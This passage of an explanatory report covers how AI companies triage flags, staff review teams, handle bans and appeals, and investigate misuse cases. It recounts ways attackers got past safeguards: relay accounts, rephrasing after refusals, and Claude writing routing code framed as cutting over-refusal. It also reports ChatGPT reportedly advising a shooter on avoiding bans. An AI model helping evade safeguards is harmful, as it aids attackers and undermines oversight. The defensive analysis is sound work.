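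The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible within any exchange. The instructions did tell the characters never to admit they were automated, but an honest companion app might give the same instruction to keep its characters in role, having already told its customers that they were talking to software. The studio differed from such an app in its advertising, which the provider does not receive with the messages.

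Clio might have grouped these conversations, since thousands of characters followed the same sequence of stages. An analyst would then have had to find the apps and read what they promised. The vast majority of the accounts belonged to relay networks, and Anthropic says its broader account-abuse checks often catch such accounts. Those checks can remove the accounts without anyone learning about the fraud. The provider then has no reason to warn the app stores or the victims.

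The studio also used other AI companies' models, one to suggest replies for the human workers and another to produce profile pictures, so no provider had records of the whole operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the companies concerned.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes its intelligence programme as a safety net for harm that automated detection misses. Tips from other companies can help the programme find such harm. OpenAI, for example, told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after being removed. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. The user also promoted shops with the same process, so many of the requests would have looked like routine marketing. Anthropic removed the account and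 built new detection based on how the operation worked.

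## Reviewing flags, banning accounts and hearing appeals

Software can decide what to do about a flagged account when the case is clear, but the other cases need a human reviewer. Human review is harder to scale than a classifier, which a company can copy onto more machines.

### From a flag to a ban

In an April 2026 post about violence, OpenAI described how its reviewers judge a flagged conversation in context. They can find a violation, escalate the case, dismiss it or give it a lower priority.

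Before that, the company has to triage the flags, sorting them by severity and urgency to decide which one a reviewer opens first. OpenAI's post does not explain its method, but useful signals include the type of harm, earlier flags on the same account, and a date or a target in the messages. A user who names a school and a day next week should go ahead of someone selling fake reviews, even if the classifier assigns a higher confidence score to the fake reviews.

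The review queue contains only what the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team once searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. More reviewers would not have helped much, because few flags for that kind of harm would have reached them.

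In the network intruder's case, a classifier might flag only the fake notice from an IT department, which could be for a phishing test that a company runs on its own staff. His earlier conversations give the reviewer a much better reason to act, especially if they all concern the same company. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see, has them work inside secure systems and holds them to confidentiality rules. Those limits protect users but probably add some time to each case.

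OpenAI weighs legal requirements, severity and earlier violations when choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The company has a zero-tolerance policy for violence, and it aims to cut off access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban.

A warning works on a user who did not know the rule, but it tells an attacker that someone has noticed him. A suspension stops the attacker while a reviewer checks the account, and the company can lift it if the user is cleared. For a suspected intruder, a short suspension is probably the better choice. If he is a hired tester, he loses a day or two of access and can send in his contract.

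If the reviewer decides to ban him, both of his accounts should close at the same time so that he can't move his work from one to the other. OpenAI also sends a limited set of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, to a deeper investigation that assesses the overall risk against structured criteria.

### How many reviewers the work takes

The classifier in the hypothetical detection example produced 10,800 correct flags and about 1.2 million false ones each week. At 15 minutes a flag, reviewing all the flags would take more than 10,000 people.

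Suppose automated triage keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 10,260 true and about 12,000 false flags, or about 22,260 cases a week. Triage also discards the flags on 540 offenders whom the classifier had correctly flagged.

reviewers = (cases per week × hours per case) / (working hours per week × share of time spent on cases)

At 15 minutes a case and 30 working hours a week, the service needs 22,260 × 0.25 / 30, or 186 reviewers who do nothing else. Reviewers also need training, and cases don't arrive evenly, so a manager might plan for reviewers to spend 80% of their time on cases, which raises the number needed to 232.

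Suppose a new model doubles the cases to 44,520 a week. The 232 reviewers, working at full capacity, clear 27,840. The backlog, meaning flagged cases still waiting for review, grows by 16,680 a week. After four weeks it holds 66,720 cases, and a new case at the back of the line waits about 17 days. To handle the doubled load with reviewers working at 80% of capacity, the company needs 464 of them.

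The doubling example leaves the time per case unchanged, which may be optimistic because a new hazard also brings kinds of cases that reviewers have never seen. If each case took 30 minutes instead of 15, the company would need 928 reviewers, four times as many as it started with.

Reviewing the most urgent cases first ensures that reviewers see the worst ones, as long as the software ranks them correctly. But when more cases arrive each week than reviewers can clear, they may never reach the lowest-ranked ones. An attacker whom the software ranks too low can therefore continue despite having been flagged.

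The Observer has reported that OpenAI has backlogs lasting months, no round-the-clock cover, and a team of uncertain size, between 12 and 60 people. OpenAI's April post and its moderation page don't give a headcount. At the pace in the example and 80% utilization, 12 people would clear 1,152 cases a week and 60 would clear 5,760. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, or six people at 30 hours each, so filling two seats would take up a whole team of 12.

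If the Observer's account is right, the damage depends on which cases were waiting. A spam case can wait two months without much harm, but a case about a user who is planning an attack for next week needs review before then. The company can't recruit and train more reviewers in a week.

### Hearing appeals

A banned OpenAI user may receive a notice explaining why. A reply in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, directs such users to the appeal link in the email they received. OpenAI may then reassess the case using any new information the user supplies, and it reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds.

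An appeal is more likely to succeed if it includes new evidence. A user banned for probing a company's servers could send a signed contract with that company, and the reviewer could call the company to check it. If the user only protests, the second reviewer has the same transcript as the first and will usually agree with the first decision.

Appeals work less well when a fault in the detection system affects many users at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored accounts it had wrongly suspended. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice, records that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes and the affected users received an email.

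Some users may have appealed too soon. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained on OpenAI's forum that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those whose appeals had already failed did not. The user believed that no human had read the appeal. OpenAI's staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. (One of their replies dates the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently by mistake.)

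Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the staff confirmed that support staff cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If a company with this kind of rule discovers that a detection system was faulty, it should review the appeals it rejected while the fault lasted, because the users can't request another review themselves.

### What the ban and appeal counts omit

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The earlier rows in this table come from two Anthropic (2025) publications, one from February and one from August. The last column is calculated from the rounded counts.

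| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |

The last row is equivalent to about 55,000 bans a week. If a person had spent 15 minutes on each ban, Anthropic would have needed more than 570 reviewers spending 80% of their working time on reviews. Software therefore probably made most of these decisions, but the company's summary does not give the proportion.

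It also doesn't break the bans down by reason, so readers can't tell weapons cases from spam rings or a relay's fake accounts. It leaves out warnings, the size of any backlog and how long reviews take. The counts don't show how many people Anthropic banned, since one person can hold hundreds of accounts.

The rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million could come from more abuse, more users, better detection or a wider definition. In August 2025, Anthropic described enforcement only against breaches of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and regional rules.

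Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Its page for the first half mentions only hash-matching for known images, while the page for the second half adds classifiers. Some of the increase may therefore come from detecting material that Anthropic would previously have missed.

The number of overturned bans is a poor measure of wrongful bans. The 1,700 bans overturned in late 2025 were about 0.12% of that period's bans, but users filed only 3.6 appeals for every 100 bans. If users who never appealed were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, there would be about 47,000 wrongful bans. That is probably too high, since a spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. Both figures also depend on reviewers having decided appeals correctly,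 since a team that rejected nearly every appeal would also report very few overturned bans.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for bans or appeals. For January to June 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to the same US clearinghouse and 794 government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI publishes separate spreadsheets under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under suspensions, so its suspension count can include users who lost no access. When one piece of content leads to several actions, OpenAI counts each one. The figures cover only users in the EU, and the list of services includes ChatGPT but not the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

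Response times also need careful reading. For a broad category of harm, OpenAI takes the median time in each subcategory and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. If one subcategory had 10,000 notices with a median of one hour and another had ten with a median of 99 hours, the category would show 50 hours, even though OpenAI had handled about half of all the notices within an hour.

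Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to publish its first community safety report in early 2027. The report, which may include more figures, will cover violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards worked in the second half of 2026. Data on how long urgent flags wait for a reviewer would be more useful than another total.

### Automated review and wrongful bans

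If software did the triage and also made the final decision, most of the staffing problem would disappear. But in the worked example, a system that banned everyone left after triage would ban about 12,000 innocent people a week, or 54% of the cases. Software that read each user's history properly would presumably do better, and Meta claims that its new moderation tools already outperform people.

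*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays New York Times reporting on the experiences of some Meta users. In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. Months later, it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have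 a human review appeals.

Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. These cases can't show how often the new system errs, because reporters chose them for having gone wrong. But the 13% is Meta's own figure, and it is hard to interpret without the human staff's error rate. It could mean that wrongful bans fell from 10% of decisions to 8.7%, which would still lock out far more people than a fall from 0.1% to 0.087%.

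A lower error rate would also not have helped Hanson, who couldn't get anyone to correct the error, so it makes sense to judge automated bans and automated appeals separately. Software can reasonably make the first decision when the violation is common, the evidence is clear and the company can easily undo the penalty. An appeal is meant to catch mistakes in that decision, but a model that reads the same transcript under the same instructions will tend to repeat them.

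Having people hear appeals also takes fairly few staff. Anthropic's 52,000 appeals come to about 2,000 a week. If each took 15 minutes and reviewers spent 80% of their working time on them, 21 people could hear them all, compared with the 570 or more needed to review every ban. Appeals about toxin research or exploit code would need specialists and more time, but even several times that number would be a small team for a company with millions of users.

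### What a ban costs the attacker

A banned attacker can try to open another account, so the value of a ban depends on how long that takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate that value. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

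In their design, the developer temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. A person reviews incidents only if they are serious enough to report to the authorities. The developer also verifies customers' identities, which makes it harder for a banned user to return.

The developer then pays a red team to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered in a given time. Real bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets the testers continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Testers can't break the law, so experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods, which might include using a stolen identity.

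The added time goes into this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number he could make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time he spends evading safeguards to get those r answers. The functions p_pre and p_post give his chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. The same answers give him the same chance of success in both cases, but safeguards make them take longer to get.

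Suppose he needs 200 answers and can get ten a day. Without safeguards, he finishes in 20 days. If the developer bans him after every 20 answers, he needs nine replacement accounts. If each account takes five days to get, the bans add 45 days, and he finishes on day 65 instead of day 20.

Many attackers would give up before then. Clymer and colleagues capture this in their estimate of yearly risk:

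R = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The developer multiplies the expected number of attempts a year (a) by the expected damage from each success (D) and by the average chance of success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If few would keep trying for 65 days, the bans remove much of the risk.

The benefit almost vanishes when new accounts are easy to get. If each replacement takes ten minutes, nine bans delay the attacker by an hour and a half, and he still finishes in about 20 days. He can also open several accounts before the first ban, as the operators did in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, or use a reseller relay, whose operator replaces the accounts for him. Even a lone user may get help avoiding bans. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a school shooter in Canada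 who reportedly got tips from ChatGPT on avoiding another ban.

An attacker can also spend money instead of time. The safety case defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. If a seller offered verified accounts at a hypothetical $100 each, nine would cost $900. The equation includes only the attacker's time, so the developer would overestimate what its bans achieve unless it converted such purchases into hours.

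Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but how much harder depends on where the company applies them. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which preserves two versions of an Anthropic help page, describes a rollout for "a few use cases", with users prompted to verify their identity when they try to access certain capabilities. If those capabilities are the dangerous ones, the check is in the right place, but an attacker who splits his project into ordinary requests may never trigger it.

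The ban also has to come in time. In the example with 20 answers per account, the attacker loses each account after two days of use. If the ban had to wait three weeks for a reviewer, he would get all 200 answers from one account and need no replacements. A backlog can therefore cancel the effect of good identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer a month to correct a deployment once it sees risk rising towards the limit. In their example simulation, someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month is quick enough. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen much faster. An attacker running a project like GPT-6 Astra's 41-hour browser attack could finish it on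 his first account, before a ban delayed him.

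## How threat intelligence teams investigate a case

When the network intruder's conversations reach a reviewer, the reviewer decides whether his account broke a rule and which penalty fits. An investigator tries to find out who he is, which companies he has already broken into, what other accounts and servers he uses, and how he is likely to come back. This can take weeks and often requires evidence from outside the AI company, so investigators presumably never look into most banned accounts.

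Anthropic organises this work around actors. Each actor gets a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group, so investigators can keep one file on them as their accounts change. Anthropic lists five stages of an investigation: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. It also says the team shares what it learns with outsiders when relevant.

### Finding a lead

Detection starts with a flag, a reviewer's concern or a tip, and ends with a decision to open an investigation or leave the case to reviewers. It often fails because nothing looks wrong. Anthropic describes a user, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to get around European export controls. The user asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, and each request seemed mundane.

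Outsiders sometimes have information that the provider lacks. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. Most of the material looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic says the project's reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. But the source of a lead can provide only weak confirmation of it, so investigators need their own evidence, such as login records.

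OpenAI's Poipet case also began with a tip. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), it came from WhatsApp, one of the messaging services the scammers used to reach their targets. OpenAI does not say what the tip contained. Its investigators found a network of linked ChatGPT accounts. They thought the users were very likely in Cambodia and likely worked around Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly connected with scam compounds. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police to collect fake fines.

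A reviewer who opened one of those accounts might have seen only a translated love letter. Investigators looking across the network also found advertisements for "chatter" jobs with free flights and visas, records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts. The Record reported that the job advertisements targeted people in India. Some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficking victims, though OpenAI says it cannot determine any individual's circumstances. The accounts broke the rules either way, but this evidence gave the authorities a reason to look for captive workers as well as fraud.

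OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its evidence with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

Tips had helped OpenAI before. It began investigating a fake-job scam after hearing from Meta, which owns WhatsApp (OpenAI, 2025). The accounts were mostly translating short comments between Urdu and English, which looks innocent. In another case, OpenAI reports, scammers sending bulk text messages to US phone numbers texted one of its investigators.

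### Reconstructing the operation

Once a case is open, investigators combine the account's history with login records and public sources. They try to work out what the actor did, which accounts and servers belong to the operation, and how far it got. They use these findings to decide which accounts to consider banning and whether to keep looking.

In one case, Anthropic connected about 70 news websites to a single Claude account. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but the operator had registered their domains within a ten-week period and ran them on the same hosting setup. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A reviewer who saw only the prompts would not have known the registration dates or publication times.

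Investigators usually know much less about what an operation achieved than about how it used the model, because they can't see what happens to the output afterward. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence about the scale of a Cambodian romance scam is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and a scammer who reports to a boss has a reason to exaggerate.

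Anthropic had the same problem with a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic graded the campaign by the spread it could confirm. It put the campaign in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence campaigns spread.

### Working out who is behind it

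Investigators use the clues to name who is responsible, or to give a description such as "a contractor for a state agency", and state how confident they are. This attribution may be incomplete. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

Confidence also varies with the claim. Anthropic had high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It had medium confidence that a contractor for government clients ran a Chinese media-monitoring operation. In a case about recruiting Uyghurs in Syria, it was fairly sure of the link to the Chinese government but had only low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a state agency.

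Many of the clues investigators use are small. OpenAI investigated accounts that were drafting emails for a supposed Hong Kong consulting company. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China, while Hong Kong usually uses traditional ones. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China.

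A clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. An investigator can write this as odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue under explanation A / chance of the clue under explanation B)

Suppose the investigator initially considers the mainland and Hong Kong equally likely, and expects 95% of mainland users and 5% of Hong Kong users to write in simplified characters. Simplified characters then shift the odds from 1:1 to 19:1 in favour of the mainland. The working hours don't change the odds, because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. Singapore shares the time zone and also uses simplified characters, so neither clue would do much to distinguish it from the mainland. The calculation also assumes that the users did not choose their script to mislead anyone.

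Stolen credentials can cause worse mistakes because they belong to a real, innocent customer. Anthropic found that a lone French-speaking hacktivist had collected exposed API keys and rotated among them during a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. This mixed the attack traffic with the key owners' own requests. An investigator who checked only the account records would have blamed the companies that owned the keys.

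Skill used to be a better clue to who was behind an operation, since only well-funded groups could run large ones. Anthropic says this clue no longer works, because a hacktivist, a criminal group and a Russian espionage operator all ran campaigns that would previously have needed a team.

Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. The operators of three Iranian accounts used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Anthropic found public sources that supported these claims. Russian freelancers building drone software also claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify that.

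A company can ban an account without identifying who is behind it. Anthropic could not attribute one anti-torpedo weapons project to a specific organisation, but it banned the account for weapons work and for breaking its regional rule. The ban would still be justified if investigators later named the wrong manufacturer. A wrong attribution does the most harm when the company publishes it or gives it to a government.

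Summaries of a case can also omit the investigators' caution. Anthropic wrote that its evidence about the Russian espionage operator was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) included a similar qualification, but the AI-generated summary above the article named Midnight Blizzard as the attacker without one.

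The accused may also dispute an attribution. HK01's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告* quotes Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that she did not know the specifics and that China opposed distortions and smears. Her objection did not address the evidence for any particular case.

### Banning the actor and telling other companies

To disrupt an operation, staff review the list of linked accounts and decide which to close and whom to tell. Banning an account does little to stop people from using a product that already works. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude, but the agency could keep using the platform because it ran on local computers with local models.

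Investigators give other companies indicators, which are specific traces of an operation such as web domains, server addresses, account names and app package names. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published domains and package names that anyone could search for. It gave Apple and Google the identities of the publishers in their app stores and details of how the apps evaded review, since those companies could remove the apps.

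Anthropic published a sample of the fake newsroom sites and an identifier that connected them to the same hosting setup. Another company could use the identifier to look for more of the sites. It would still have to check each match, because an indicator can go out of date. For example, an ordinary business may now be renting a server that a scammer once used.

### Turning a finding into a detection rule

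In the last stage, investigators and the staff who maintain the safeguards decide what to change. Server addresses and email accounts are easy to replace, so Anthropic often builds detection around behaviour. Anthropic describes an actor in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The actor's program requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts each time. Anthropic expected the actor to open new accounts, so it built detection around how the operation worked.

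The company does not publish the rule, but staff could write one based on the batch. A search for 15 headlines would also catch newsrooms and marketing agencies, so staff could require all three numbers, Bengali text, political subjects and automated requests, then run the rule on the previous month's traffic.

Suppose the rule matches 40 accounts, including the 29 the investigators already know. Reviewers would read the other 11. If eight belong to a legitimate news agency, the rule needs another condition. If all 11 belong to the same actor, the investigators missed part of the network. Until staff have done this check, the rule should flag accounts for a reviewer rather than restrict them automatically.

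The actor can evade an exact rule by asking for 16 headlines. Staff can loosen the rule to catch some variations, but it will then flag more innocent users, whose cases someone has to review. Staff also have to keep the rule up to date, so each investigation can add a little permanent work.

Other findings lead to changes in the model. In a Chinese police surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report, but the user got a similar result by asking again. Anthropic says it is using the findings to train models and build new safeguards.

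### The chikungunya grant and the platform behind it

Biological case study 1 in Anthropic's September 2026 report went through all these stages. It began in May 2026 with the blocked grant application on chikungunya virus. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found the combination of the research and the institute worrying enough to investigate, even though the evidence suggested that the biology classifier had blocked every related exchange.

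Investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent traffic through US servers to evade the regional block and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside that service, which is probably how investigators learned so much about the platform.

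The developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks. To improve the service, they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered.

Within a month of the blocked request, Anthropic had finished the investigation and banned all the accounts it had associated with the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with the affected AI laboratories and government authorities.

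The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic says it continues to ban related accounts as it detects them.

Investigators learned more when the operator began sending the platform's biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing a change, the developer tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The new routing reduces the dangerous help that the scientists get from Claude, but it also moves the most worrying requests to models whose traffic Anthropic cannot see.

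The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. They described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function rather than gains, which could mean that the work had changed or that the researchers wanted it to look safer.

None of this establishes that the scientists were making a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Kanchwala's headline, *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, went further. The article covered five cases, including the two toxin cases in which Claude had largely helped the users.

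Gounder quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who says it is not possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He notes that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a project, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country has an active programme. The evasion could mean that the researchers wanted secrecy, or that they wanted the best tools for their careers. An AI company can see the evasion in its own records, but it would have to look elsewhere for most of the evidence Koblentz lists.

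Anthropic also looked beyond individual cases by searching 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Affiliation with such an institution is therefore weak evidence against a scientist, although the search missed any work that Anthropic did not connect to an institution.

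Gounder notes that the company did not say how many of the 35 projects had that potential. If, for example, five did, and each investigation took equally long, a team that fully investigated every project would spend about six-sevenths of its time on ordinary science.

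## What developers' misuse reports show

AI companies publish some of their investigations as threat reports. A manager estimating how many investigators the next model will require might start with these reports, since few other public sources describe real misuse. They describe what particular attackers did well, but are much weaker evidence of how common misuse is and how quickly companies stop it.

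### What each company can see

Anthropic released its latest report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these are the "most notable and novel" cases it has found, not typical ones.

OpenAI also selects its cases. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Three of the case studies in that report were headed "Cyber Operation", but none were in the February 2026 report, which mainly covered scams and covert influence campaigns. Hackers presumably kept using ChatGPT between the two reports, so the number of case studies does not show whether this kind of misuse is rising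 or falling.

Google has a wider range of evidence. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from Google's threat intelligence group, draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies respond to break-ins. The February 2026 edition covers the last quarter of 2025. Another edition includes misuse of other companies' AI tools.

Microsoft mostly observes attacks from the target's side. For its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) uses security data from billions of users and millions of organisations. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) introduces the previous edition, which covers trends from July 2024. Both editions cover cyberattacks in general, with AI as one topic.

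These differences affect attribution. An AI developer has the prompts, so it knows that someone used its model, but it often has to guess who. OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose working hours and interests were consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but said it could not independently attribute the accounts to them. Microsoft can know who an attacker is but have to infer whether they used AI. Data Privacy + Security Insider describes a Microsoft report of 6 March 2026 on how attackers use AI. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*, Microsoft suspected that a group it calls Coral Sleet had used AI because its code had traits such as emoji markers. That is reasonable evidence, but human programmers use emoji too. Google was also careful, saying only that it believed an attacker had used AI to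 develop a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about).

The companies also differ in the technical indicators they share. For its hacking cases, Anthropic published server addresses, domains and Telegram group numbers, which any network administrator can search for. For some surveillance cases, it published the actors' report templates and vocabulary, which are mainly useful to another AI company that can search prompts. For its October 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI said it had shared indicators with industry partners.

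Their measures of harm are harder to reconcile. OpenAI looked for evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources, and found none. Anthropic estimates "uplift", meaning how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. If a thief used a model to do in three hours what used to take a team a week, using only well-known methods, Anthropic would report a large effect and OpenAI would report no new ability. The companies may disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic also says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic's measure is more useful for staffing, because faster attackers can reach more victims before anyone reviews their accounts.

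### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of banned hacking accounts comes closest to proper statistics. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts, which the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked the 832 for which they had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods. A shorter version of the study, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), notes that these are only a subset of the accounts the company banned.

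The researchers summarized each account's activity and extracted the methods described in the summary. They matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into broad tactics, such as avoiding detection, and the specific techniques used to carry them out. This produced 13,873 recorded actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

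Most of the activity was preparation. The researchers found that 560 accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware and 64.7% had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. More than 6.5% of the attackers may have moved through a network, since some could have done it by hand or with another model. The researchers would also have missed any lateral movement that the summaries left out.

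In Anthropic's September report, by contrast, AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the hacking operations. Some of the difference may reflect a real change, since that report covers later months, but much of it is probably because the report selected notable cases. A manager who relied only on the September report would expect far too many live break-ins and too few people writing malware.

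In the study, the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers carry out riskier operations, though they say better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Better detection could produce the whole increase. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 40% of the low-risk group and 20% of the higher-risk group:

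200 / (400 + 200) = 33%

It then improves its detection of live break-ins and catches 51% of the higher-risk group, with no change for the others:

510 / (400 + 510) = 56%

The attackers are the same as before, but the banned accounts look much more dangerous. Choosing accounts with detailed records could also make the accounts look more dangerous if investigators began documenting serious cases more thoroughly.

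Guru and colleagues also point to changes in technique. Between the two halves, attempts to list the accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. These changes fit their explanation, but better detection could also explain them because the data come from the same selected accounts. A fairer comparison would include only accounts, from either half, that the detectors used at the start of the study would have caught.

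The study also can't show the rate of misuse among all Claude users, because that rate would have to include people Anthropic never caught. Dividing 832 by the total number of users would give only the share whom Anthropic had banned for hacking and documented well.

### How long activity ran before a ban

The Russian espionage operator that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated much of its work. AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic does not say when the operator started using Claude or when it lost access, so readers can't tell whether this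 took weeks or months.

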